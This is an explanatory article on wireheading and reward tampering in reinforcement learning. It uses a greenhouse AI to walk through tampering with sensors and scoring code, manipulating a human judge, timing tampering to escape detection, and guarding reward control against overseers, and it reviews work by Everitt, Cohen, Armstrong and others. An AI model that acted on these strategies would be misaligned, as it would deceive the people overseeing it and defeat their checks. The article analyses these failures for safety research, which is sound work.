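# Wireheading and the manipulation of people by a general AI given a narrow task

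## The task, the signal and the system that is asked

In artificial intelligence (AI), *wireheading* means taking control of the process that measures success instead of achieving the success. A machine whose job is to warm a room wireheads if it heats the thermometer instead of the room. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's informed judgement through deception, pressure or playing on a weakness. The two overlap because people often do part of the measuring. If a job counts as done when someone approves of it, a system can manipulate that person into approving, much as the machine can heat the thermometer.

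Wireheading and the manipulation of people are most acute as problems when a general AI has a narrow task. A narrow task is a job with one limited result in the outside world, such as a warm room. A general AI is a system that can model and act on much more of the world than its task involves, including its own hardware and the people around it. It receives the task as a *signal*, such as a sensor reading, a computed score or a person's verdict. The people who set the task want the result, but the AI may have several ways to raise the signal without changing the result.

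### A greenhouse at 22 °C

In a simple example, a grower wants the air in a greenhouse at 22 °C and gives the job to a general AI. A thermometer among the plants records the temperature in a log. A program uses the log to compute a score, which is highest when the logged temperature is 22 °C. Each week the grower looks over the log, perhaps walks through the greenhouse, and decides whether to approve the work. The AI runs the heaters and vents. It can also run code on the greenhouse computer, send messages and order parts, since the job involves repairs and fuel deliveries.

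That gives the AI five things to act on:

- The air, which is what the grower has in mind. The AI can burn more gas, open a vent or draw the shades.
- The thermometer. It hangs in the same greenhouse, and a small heat source beside it would move the reading and do next to nothing for the plants.
- The scoring program. It is a file on a computer, and anyone with permission to edit the file can change how a temperature becomes a score.
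- The grower, who is a *judge*: a person whose verdict is part of the signal. The AI's weekly report can inform that verdict or mislead it.
- Other people, who have no say in the score but can help or obstruct. A fuel supplier can deliver early or late, an electrician can cut the power, and a neighbour can complain about the fans.

The thermometer, the log, the program and the grower form the *measurement channel*, the chain that turns the state of the world into the signal. The channel exists to measure the air. A careful engineer might well build it this way.

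### Agent, state, observation, reward, policy

The terms for describing such a set-up come from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical reward. The *agent* is whatever chooses what to do, here the AI. An *action* is one of its choices, such as turning up a heater or sending a message. The *state* is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what happens next. In the greenhouse, it includes the actual air temperature, the condition of the thermometer, the text of the scoring program and the grower's current beliefs. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as the latest line of the log. The *reward* is the number the agent receives in response, and the *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed.

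The standard way to combine these is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in state S_t and the agent takes action A_t. The transition function T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t) gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters. Each state yields a reward R_t, and a standard RL agent picks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over all steps. In the simplest version, the agent sees the whole state, but the greenhouse AI sees only part of it and has to infer the air temperature from the thermometer reading.

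### Intended and observed reward

The textbook framework assumes that a designer can attach rewards to states so that collecting the most reward means doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and distinguishes two quantities. The *intended reward*, R*, would encourage the agent to complete the task its designers had in mind. The *observed reward*, R, is the number the agent actually receives. It comes from a physical process made up of a reward function running on a computer, a mechanism that gathers sensor data for the function and, in some systems, a way for the user to update the function.

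For the greenhouse the difference fits on two lines. Let f be the scoring rule the grower wanted, and f_t the rule that the program contains at time t. Then

R* = f(temperature of the air)

R = f_t(temperature in the log)

R can differ from R* because the log no longer matches the air, or because f_t is no longer f. The program has a subscript because it is part of the world and may change over time. Everitt and colleagues keep a single reward functional R and put the star on its parameter, so that Θ* is the intended function and Θ_t is whatever function the machine is running at time t. R also includes the grower's sign-off, while R* includes the verdict the grower would give after seeing how warm the air had really been.

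As long as the thermometer works, nobody touches the program and the grower is well informed, R and R* are equal. Raising one raises the other, and the grower could not tell from the log whether the AI's policy served the air or the score. An agent that maximises R in the mathematical sense has no separate access to R*. (Whether real trained systems are maximisers of that kind is an empirical matter, and the definitions do not settle it.)

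For any of this to go wrong, the agent must also act in the same environment in which its rewards are computed. Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can arise under this condition. No legal move in chess can affect the code that records who won, but the greenhouse AI works in the building where its thermometer hangs and on the computer that runs its scoring program.

### What "general" adds to a thermostat

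An ordinary wall thermostat also has to hold a temperature and works from a signal. It compares a reading with a set point and switches the heater on or off. If a lamp next to it warms the sensor, the heater stays off while the room cools, which is a gap between R and R*. But the thermostat cannot create that gap itself, because it can only switch the heater, and nothing in its mechanism represents the sensor as an object that might be wrong.

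Generality changes both of these limits. A more general system has more actions, some of which can affect the lamp, the sensor or the person reading the log. It also has a wider model, in which "the reading rises" and "the air warms" are separate events with separate causes. Everitt and colleagues show how much this width can vary. They suggest that for a robot vacuum cleaner, the state may be only the positions of the dirt and of the objects in its way, while for an agent that interacts with the wider world, it may be useful to include the entire universe in the state. The state then includes the thermometer, the scoring program and the grower, so an action might change any of them.

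Generality in a controller is a matter of degree. A thermostat that learns the household's hours is slightly more general than one that does not, a climate computer with a weather forecast and twenty motors is more general still, and an AI agent with a command line and an e-mail account is much more general than either. It is also unclear how much understanding a system needs before these routes to the signal matter. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to use them or could do so in other ways. For example, a controller that learns by trial and error might find that opening one particular vent brings unusually high reward, because the vent blows warm air across the thermometer, and it could settle on that vent without representing the thermometer at all. A wider model and a longer list of actions add routes and make it possible for a system to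 deliberately plan to use them, but a fairly simple system can find one by accident.

### The rats of 1954

The word "wirehead" is older than its use for machines. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces it to 1950s experiments in which rats could send an electric current into their own brains. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, published the first of these experiments from McGill University.

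James Olds made the discovery by accident. He was a newcomer with no experience of animal work, and he meant to place an electrode in the reticular activating system, a part of the brainstem involved in wakefulness. Milner (2014) recalls that Olds used a hand-held switch to stimulate the rat as it wandered over a bench top, and noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the current. Milner and a fellow student were sceptical, because they had stimulated the same region before and their rats had avoided the places where they received the current. They said they would believe Olds if the rat worked for the current in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that delivers a reward. The department did not own one, so Milner built one, and the rat quickly passed the test. An X-ray later showed the electrode tip near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus and well away from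 the target.

In the experiment that followed, rats were in such a box on two consecutive days. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes a three-hour period in which each press of the lever sent a current into the brain, followed by thirty minutes in which it sent none. Olds and Milner compared how often the rats pressed with and without the current. At some brain sites the rats pressed regularly for the current, at others they avoided it, and at many it made no difference.

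The version of this story found in writing on AI is much more dramatic. Everitt and colleagues say that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. Yampolskiy writes that the lever displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to an early death. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, some of the rats pressed the lever until they died of hunger or thirst. No rat could have starved to death in the 1954 experiment, because its sessions were far too short. Some rats may have starved at a lever in a later experiment with a different schedule.

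The other claims are partly right. Olds described an early test of hunger in *Scientific American* in 1956, in a passage that HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints. He starved a rat for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm, where it always stopped, and it never reached the food. The same passage contains evidence against the claim about sleep. When the experimenter switched off the current, the first rat in the Skinner box pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

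*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) showed that a rat's lever pressing depended heavily on where its electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down. One with its electrode in the septal area, the region in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed about 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for only an hour a day, and about 1,000 times in a day when it had access all day, which looks like ordinary satiation. The electrified grid in popular accounts is also real, but it comes from this later work. Well-fed rats crossed it for brain stimulation at shock levels that stopped rats running for food after a day without any.

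The longest test is the hardest to reconcile with the deaths. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat constant access to the lever for twenty days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, roughly 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the session. No rat lives for twenty days without water, so this one must have drunk. This was only one animal, but it shows that a rat can press almost constantly and survive.

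### From rats to machines

By the time Yampolskiy wrote, "wireheading" had become a general term for triggering a reward system directly instead of doing the things that normally earn the reward. Authors differ on what the term includes. Here it covers any case of taking over the measurement channel instead of producing the intended result.

Yampolskiy's two historical cases in machines both come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries and that could rewrite its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it inert in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing. In the other case, a rule arose that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed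 them, and so took a share of the credit for almost anything that went well. As a remedy, Lenat moved the evaluation code out of Eurisko's reach.

Eurisko also shows a limit of the comparison with the rats. The hungry rat in the maze illustrates how a signal can be detached from its result, since it got the reward without the meal. But experimenters had implanted the wire and placed the current in the rat's path, so the rat only had to stop there. Eurisko found its shortcuts by changing its own rules, and the greenhouse AI would also have to find or create a way to control its signal. This is why it matters so much how wide a range of actions a system can take and how much its model covers.

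Pleasure is the other difference. The title of Olds and Milner's paper refers to positive reinforcement, which means only that a behaviour becomes more frequent. The *Montreal Star* announced a brain "Pleasure Area" in a front-page headline in March 1954, nine months before the paper appeared. Milner recalls that he and Olds thought parts of the report were over the top and wrote to the newspaper about it. The pleasure interpretation lasted anyway, and Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits the two men with bringing pleasure into the brain. The narrower idea of reinforcement is enough to describe machines, because an RL agent's reward is a number, and a policy can come to favour whatever raises that number without the system enjoying anything.

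"Wireheading" has a second meaning, in which an AI directly alters people's state and leaves its own reward mechanism alone. AISafety.info describes thought experiments in which a powerful AI, told to make humans happy, does so by pumping them full of heroin.

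## Why broad reasoning opens other ways to satisfy a narrow objective

An AI's objective is a function of its signal, so the AI could satisfy it by changing anything that causes the signal. In the greenhouse, it could heat the air, but it could also tamper with the thermometer, change the scoring program or influence the grower's opinion. An agent that ranks plans by expected score will heat the air only if it expects that plan to score highest.

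An AI with a broader world model can find more ways to raise its score, and one with a broader set of actions can use more of them. Narrowing the task does not remove these options, because it limits what counts as success but not how the AI achieves it. A human gardener paid according to the log would have the same options, but would also have a conscience and a reputation to protect, neither of which is part of the score.

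*General agents need world models* gives a formal argument that a generally competent agent must have learned a model of its environment, even if it was trained only to act well and nobody built a model in. The argument applies to an agent that keeps its regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible performance, within a bound over a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks. This does not prove that the model covers any particular thermometer. But the greenhouse job includes repairs, so the AI needs to know how thermometers fail, and it could use that knowledge to cause a failure.

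### The directed-path test

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. They look for such goals with a *causal influence diagram*. Squares in the diagram are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point forward. Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from an action to a reward.

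The greenhouse has at least four such paths:

- action → heaters → air → log → reward
- action → heat source by the thermometer → log → reward
- action → scoring program → reward
- action → weekly report → grower's verdict → reward

The weather affects the air and so the reward, but it isn't on a path from the AI's actions to the reward, because no arrow runs from those actions to the weather. The AI can annoy the neighbour with noisy fans, but if the neighbour's mood has no effect on the reward, the AI has no reason to soothe or silence the neighbour. If the neighbour can get the council to restrict the fans, however, an arrow runs from the neighbour to the air, and the AI has a reason to influence the neighbour.

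Everitt and colleagues add that when a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. Suppose the greenhouse has a second thermometer, which the AI reads to decide when to heat but which does not feed the log. A false reading there cannot raise the score and can only worsen the AI's decisions, so the AI has reason to keep that thermometer accurate even if it falsifies the one that feeds the log.

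*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states the test formally. In its example, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks, and the posts can also change the user's opinions. To isolate the effect of the opinions, the post is fixed at a default, and the test is whether the number of clicks could change if the user held the opinions that some other post would have produced. If it could, the system can influence the number of clicks it gets through the user's opinions, so the opinions are a possible means. In the greenhouse, the same test leaves the heaters alone and sets the thermometer to the value it would have had with a heat source beside it. If the score changes, the thermometer is a possible means.

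They prove that the path test is sound and complete for problems with a single decision. *Sound* means that if there is no path through X, no situation that fits the diagram contains an incentive to control X. *Complete* means that if there is a path, at least one situation that fits the diagram contains such an incentive, though others may not. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend on X, not that it does. For example, the arrow from the heat source to the log could stand for a strong effect or, if the thermometer has a good shield, almost none.

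Even when the diagram seems to rule something out, it may be wrong, because people draw it from what they know about the greenhouse, and a missing arrow can hide a path. This weakness matters most for general systems, because a system that models more of the world than its designers did may model connections that they left out of the diagram.

An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, whereas an incentive depends on whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. A controller that learned by trial and error to open a vent near the thermometer does not intend to deceive anyone, even though the incentive shaped what it learned.

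### When tampering pays

How well each lever works decides which one the agent should choose, and the diagram leaves that out. Some invented numbers for the greenhouse fill it in. Suppose that heating puts the log in range on 85% of days, because the boiler cannot keep up on the coldest nights, and that warming the thermometer puts it in range on 99%. The AI earns 1 for a day in range and 0 for any other day. The grower catches tampering at once with probability q, and the AI then earns nothing for that day. Tampering has the higher expected reward when

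(1 − q) × 0.99 > 0.85

which means when q is below about 14%. More generally, if heating works on a fraction h of days and tampering on a fraction w, the threshold is 1 − h/w.

| Heating succeeds on | Tampering pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| 98% of days | 1% |
| 85% of days | 14% |
| 50% of days | 49% |
| 20% of days | 80% |

A more reliable boiler therefore protects the grower much as closer inspection does. If the boiler works on 98% of days, catching tampering 2% of the time is enough to make heating the better choice. If it works on only 20% of days, the grower has to catch tampering 80% of the time. Hard tasks are often hard to check as well, in which case h and q are both low.

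The AI may also not have to choose a strategy in advance. On a freezing evening, it might predict from the forecast that the boiler will fail that night, so heating would earn no reward. Getting caught warming the thermometer would also earn nothing, so warming it has the higher expected reward at any q below 100%. A penalty that only cancels the day's reward therefore cannot deter an AI that already expects to earn none that day.

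A penalty is much stronger when it also takes away future rewards. Suppose the season has 100 days, the AI has no forecast, and the grower removes it for the rest of the season if it is caught warming the thermometer. Suppose also that the chance of catching it is 1% a day, far below the 14% threshold for a single day. An AI that maximises its expected total will heat honestly for the first 85 days, because it has many future rewards to lose, and will warm the thermometer for the last 15. The grower would learn nothing about the end of the season from the 85 days of good work.

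So far q, the chance that the grower catches the tampering, has been fixed, but it depends on the AI as well as on the grower. Compare two systems under the single-day penalty. The weaker one keeps the log in range on 85% of days by heating, and the grower would catch it tampering 20% of the time, so it should heat. The stronger one keeps the log in range on 98% of days by heating, but the grower would catch it tampering only 0.5% of the time. That is below its threshold of 1%, so it should tamper, even though it is much better at heating. Greater ability makes tampering more attractive if it lowers the chance of detection faster than it lowers the chance that heating fails. The AI can also work to lower q, for example by writing a report that makes a visit to the greenhouse seem unnecessary.

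Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that when there is no detection, an agent's best policy is to tamper with its reward at every step. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that every state offers a tampering action with an expected reward of 1, and that honest actions yield at most r, where r is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much, tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ). One honest action followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r, which is positive and doesn't depend on γ, so the result holds however patient the agent is.

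The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions, including that tampering is always available and always earns the maximum reward. A grower can break the first of these by removing the heat source and the second by docking the reward. The greenhouse calculation allows for both actions, so tampering may or may not be the better option.

Both the lemma and the calculation describe the best policy, which training rarely produces. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall into three errors: the model may be too limited to represent the best policy, the training data are a finite and imperfect sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best settings. In practice all three errors are above zero, so a trained model almost certainly falls short of its objective. It may miss tampering that would help it meet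 the objective, but it may also tamper when that does not help. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), trained agents tampered and left undone a task that the best policy would have finished.

### The message and what it refers to

The calculation assumes the AI knows that its score depends directly on the thermometer and only indirectly on the air. An AI that learns its goal from rewards has to work this out. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would do so, and that this would lead it to tamper with its reward. Their argument starts from an ambiguity in what the agent can learn from a reward. When people send a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

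In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 that shows how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The box is always right, so there is no problem of measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

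Two models fit everything the agent has seen. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the *proximal* model, it equals the number that reaches the camera. The two numbers are the same as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test the models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then equals the number on the paper, which shows that the distal model is wrong. No similar experiment could count against the proximal model, because every reward the agent receives has come through the camera.

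One possible remedy is to put paper in front of the camera during training and press a button that means "this reward does not count". Cohen replies that the proximal model would still fit the training data with a small amendment, namely that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Each measure of this kind makes the proximal model somewhat more complicated, and he leaves open whether enough of these measures could make an agent disregard that model.

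The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, and it can find such a plan.
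6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen gives chess as an example where the assumption about bias fails. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than the proximal model, "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game, and I get reward when that computer records a win". The program would take the simpler model for granted and never test it. But for an agent that must already understand cameras, computers and wiring to do its job, such as the greenhouse AI that repairs the sensors, representing the proximal model adds almost no complexity. Broad knowledge therefore removes a protection that the chess program has. How strong the remaining bias would be in a real trained network is unknown.

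The assumption that a test sacrifices little reward looks safe when the test uses a sheet of paper, but less so when someone is watching. If the grower sees the AI hold a lamp to the thermometer, the grower may take the AI off the job. Cohen accepts that a test also sacrifices relatively more for an agent that plans only for the next few rewards. An agent can be deliberately designed not to plan rationally, and Cohen has designed one, but he expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that plan rationally.

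The assumption about hypotheses is more open to dispute. It is most convincing for an agent that must discover its goal as it acts, such as Cohen's example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, and has to find out early in each game what earns points. But an operator can tell the greenhouse AI in words to keep the air at 22 °C. Cohen's answer is that he has seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that picks actions according to the sentence's meaning, though he does not call it impossible. Language models now routinely act on written instructions, which weakens his answer but does not refute it, because developers train many of those models partly with rewards and human approval, and that training has the same ambiguity about what the reward was for.

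### From tampering to guarding

The first four assumptions lead only to an agent that controls what its camera sees. The more alarming conclusion, that the agent would defend that control, also requires a long time horizon and the assumptions about lasting control and about beating people. Once the agent receives the maximum reward, it can only improve the chance that the reward continues. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. The agent can always use more energy to protect its sensors. An article in The Decoder lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the risks that more energy would reduce.

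In the greenhouse example, warming the thermometer without getting caught earns a reward of 99 over a 100-day season. If the AI could build a defence that cut the risk of losing the whole season to a freak accident from one in a million to one in ten million, it would gain less than a ten-thousandth of one day's reward. Even a small loss of reward from doing the work would outweigh that gain. Cohen considers an improvement of exactly this size and concludes that the agent would make it. He notes that people are averse to expending energy, whereas an agent that only maximises reward has no such aversion unless someone builds one in. That is correct, but it means that the case for the agent building defences without limit depends on a very long future and on the agent losing no reward by using resources.

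The same AI has a far better reason to guard against the grower than against asteroids. With a 1% daily chance of detection, its best plan for the season has an expected value of about 86 days' reward. Stopping the grower from checking would raise that by about 13 days, to 99. An agent with a fixed end date and fairly ordinary powers could therefore have a good reason to keep a person from looking at a thermometer.

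Cohen says that an agent that did something obviously bad but fell short of taking over the world would be switched off, so trying would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. On his account, agents too weak to take over would behave well, and people could infer little from this about stronger ones. This argument leaves out tampering too small for anyone to notice. For example, the greenhouse AI could warm a thermometer for two weeks without having to defeat the grower.

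Cohen also doubts that people could use other AI systems as guards. If those systems want to control their own rewards, a more advanced agent could offer to secure rewards for all of them in return for their silence, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument applies to guards that also want long-term reward. A guard that earns a single reward for each report and doesn't care about later rewards would have less reason to accept.

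### Understanding what was meant

Many people find it absurd that a system clever enough to do all this could not understand what a greenhouse is for. An AI that knows how thermometers, scoring programs and growers work must also know that the grower wants warm plants. If it didn't, it is hard to see how it could have ordered the right fuel or written a sensible report.

The objection is right that a highly general AI would very probably know what the grower meant. But its actions also depend on what it uses that knowledge for. A tax adviser who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, and that knowledge helps with the search. Similarly, an AI that ranks plans by expected score can predict that the grower would object to a warm thermometer and so choose a time when the grower is away, which means that better understanding lowers q for such a system.

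A better version of the objection concerns training. From the beginning, developers reward a system for interpreting requests as people meant them, asking when a request is unclear and showing a plan before carrying it out. A system that responded to "keep it at 22 °C" by warming only the area around the sensor would fail its early tests, and nobody would put it in charge of a greenhouse. After much training of this kind, the system may judge every plan by its idea of what people want, including a plan to tamper. It could then understand how to raise its score by tampering, but reject the plan because it predicts that the plants would be ruined.

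This is possible because, as *Reward Function Design* explains, a common type of RL system rates far-sighted plans with a learned value function, which is its own estimate of how good things are. The system gets the real reward only after it has carried out a plan. If the value function has come to depend on whether the plants are warm, it gives a low rating to a plan to heat the thermometer. The AI then never tries that plan, so it never gets the reward that would have raised the rating.

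The reply is that a system with a different aim could also do well in the same training. While the grower can correct it, an AI that cares only about its score has good reason to ask questions, show its plans and interpret requests generously, because this earns approval. Its record would look just like that of an AI that cares about the plants. Training also tends to pull the value function towards the real reward, which comes from the log and the grower's verdict. If tampering succeeds during training, the training reinforces it. The value function is also least reliable for new and inventive plans, because the system has no experience of anything similar.

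Both sides agree that a general system would know what people meant, so appealing to its intelligence cannot settle the dispute. They disagree about what training teaches the system to do with that knowledge. As long as the log matches the air, every reward is equally consistent with aiming for the right log and aiming for the right air. Rewards can distinguish the two aims only on days when the log shows the right conditions but the air does not have them. On those days, the AI that aimed for the right log earns more reward, unless the grower notices.

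## Telling the routes apart

The greenhouse AI can earn a full score in a cold greenhouse in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss another. A second thermometer would expose a heat source placed beside the first, but it would not catch an AI that had persuaded the grower to accept 15 °C. Researchers have sorted such cases by whether the agent changed the process that computes its reward, by the size of what it changed, and by which of its own components it changed. These criteria mostly give the same classification when the agent tampers with sensors or programs, but different ones when it manipulates people.

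### Gaming and tampering

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without achieving the intended result. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *Defining AI wireheading*, Tom Everitt divided it into *gaming* and *tampering*. An agent games its reward when it exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward without changing that process, and tampers when it changes the process.

Suppose the greenhouse thermometer writes to the log every hour on the hour. An AI that burns gas for ten minutes before each entry and lets the air cool in between is gaming, because every entry is true and the thermometer and the program are intact. An AI that resets the logger's clock so that the logger records only the warmest part of the day is tampering.

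The best-known case of gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Their trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Without changing the game's code, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way round the course.

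In another game, Super Mario World, an agent could in theory tamper with its score, because a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives this example and concedes that the known cases of this kind are somewhat contrived. Both the boat agent and the Mario agent would use only the game's controls, so the permitted moves do not separate gaming from tampering. The Mario exploit would change how the scoring works, whereas the boat's laps leave it intact.

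Everitt subdivides tampering by its target, which can be the reward function, the observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. *Reward-function tampering* changes the program or parameters that compute the reward. *Input tampering* makes the sensors report false information to that program. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* has a similar list, but lists the code that computes the reward and the memory register that holds the result as separate targets.

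The line between gaming and tampering depends on how much counts as part of "the process". Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a kind of reward tampering, but they also call it a variety of gaming, in which an intact reward function receives false input. A heat source beside the thermometer fits both descriptions, because it leaves the scoring program intact but corrupts the temperature reading the program receives. In this report, the measurement channel includes the sensors, so the heat source counts as tampering.

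A language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward is harder to classify. Africa and Ting call it wireheading when such a model gives its own poor work a high grade, because the grade affects the measurement directly, while an honest action could affect it only by changing the thing measured. But the developers gave the model control of the grade, and the model alters no part of the process by using it, so this looks more like gaming under Everitt's division.

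"Gaming" also has a wider sense. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, which includes tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) connects reward hacking with what models learn in training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use.

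Using one label for different behaviours can make evidence look stronger than it is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two studies to review under "reward hacking". One tested whether reasoning models game a task, and the other tested whether language models go on to rewrite their own reward functions. The review warns that the behaviours are related but distinct, so a positive result for one does not replicate a result for the other.

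### Narrow channels and air pressure

Armstrong sorts cases by the size of the measurement channel. On his definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel (one much smaller than what it measures) instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel then fails to measure the goal.

Armstrong's example is an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. It could rewrite its internal reward counter, modify the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It could also seize all the world's barometers and set them to record high pressure, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. He calls all of these wireheading, because a counter, a few people's statements and the air around some instruments are all tiny compared with the atmosphere.

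The AI could also raise the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would be a terrible way to give people the better weather they had hoped for. Armstrong calls this a failure of alignment, meaning that the AI's aims differ from people's, but he does not call it wireheading. The AI has changed the world on the same scale as its goal, and the barometers still measure the pressure correctly. Building one dome around the whole planet and pumping in extra air would not be wireheading either, for the same reason.

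Small domes could grow until they merged into one, so some domes must be borderline cases, as Armstrong accepts. A commenter on his post objects that no reasonably simple objective would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. An objective about barometers would lead to small domes, and one about the atmosphere would lead to a single large dome. That may be true of an AI with unlimited materials, but shortages can produce intermediate cases. A greenhouse AI that is low on gas might warm only the bench under the thermometer. If all the seedlings are on that bench, the heating has achieved most of its purpose. If they are spread over twenty benches, the AI has warmed the thermometer and only a few of the plants. The bench is the same size in both cases, so whether warming it is "narrow" depends on the goal.

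Whether an AI is wireheading at all can depend on what its developers wanted. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a person who tests an AI and presses a button if it seems to behave well. The button alone determines the AI's reward, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This is wireheading if the developers wanted an honest test. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the developers want to get rid of, the same software and behaviour are not wireheading, because the AI has done what they wanted. The inspector is still deceived, so an AI can manipulate someone without wireheading.

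Armstrong also separates wireheading from other cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. A school that teaches to the test pursues exam results and educates its pupils somewhat less well. It would be taking control of a narrow channel if it altered the marks. Drilling skills and memorising facts don't amount to that, except in extreme cases, because teachers would do these things anyway.

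Armstrong thinks the agent's loop of hitting targets in CoastRunners is probably not wireheading, because the agent's world is small and hitting targets is what it is supposed to do there. He would be more willing to use the word if an agent found a similar loop in SimCity, whose score is meant to reflect tax revenue, population, amenities and much else about a city. Under Everitt's division, both loops would count as gaming, because neither agent would have changed how its game keeps score. Armstrong's "wireheading" can therefore include some gaming, if the exploit is narrow enough compared with the goal.

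### Parts of an embedded agent

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, start from the agent's own machinery. An *embedded* agent is part of the world it acts on, so its actions can reach the components that it runs on. They list six components that it might change:

- the reward signal, which in the greenhouse is the score that reaches the AI
- the reward function, which is the scoring program
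- the observation signal, which is the latest line of the log
- the observation function, which is the way the thermometer and its wiring turn warmth into a logged figure
- the agent's beliefs, such as its estimate of the air temperature
- the rule by which it updates those beliefs

What an agent has reason to tamper with depends on what its reward is based on. It has a reason to falsify its observations, for example, only if the reward depends on them. A cleaning robot that is penalized for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. This doesn't work if the reward is based on the robot's beliefs, because closing its eyes gives it no reason to believe that the dirt has gone. But a robot that can edit its own memory could still get the reward by writing in the belief that the room is clean.

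Majha and colleagues simulated changes to the first four components, but not to beliefs or their updating, on a small board of squares. Their agent approximated AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent. In each version, stepping on a blue tile made one of the changes. In one, the tile set every later reward to about 10^16, far above anything the agent could collect by ordinary play. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but agents that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. Because the tile was designed to give more reward than anything else on the board, the result mainly confirms that a capable planner will find the square with the highest reward.

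Majha and colleagues' definition counts an action on any of these components as wireheading, even if the component works better afterwards. A greenhouse AI that wipes grime off the thermometer as part of its job would be wireheading, because it has changed how warmth becomes a logged figure. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may wrongly include cases in which the agent corrects a human mistake. Armstrong avoids the problem by requiring that the channel fail to measure the goal after the manipulation. Everitt and colleagues avoid it by requiring that the relationship between the sensor's report and the relevant facts move outside its intended range.

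### Where the classifications disagree

Armstrong gave his own verdicts on the weather AI, and the other two definitions can be applied to the same cases.

| What the weather AI does | Does it control a narrow channel? | Is it gaming or tampering? | Which of the six components changes? |
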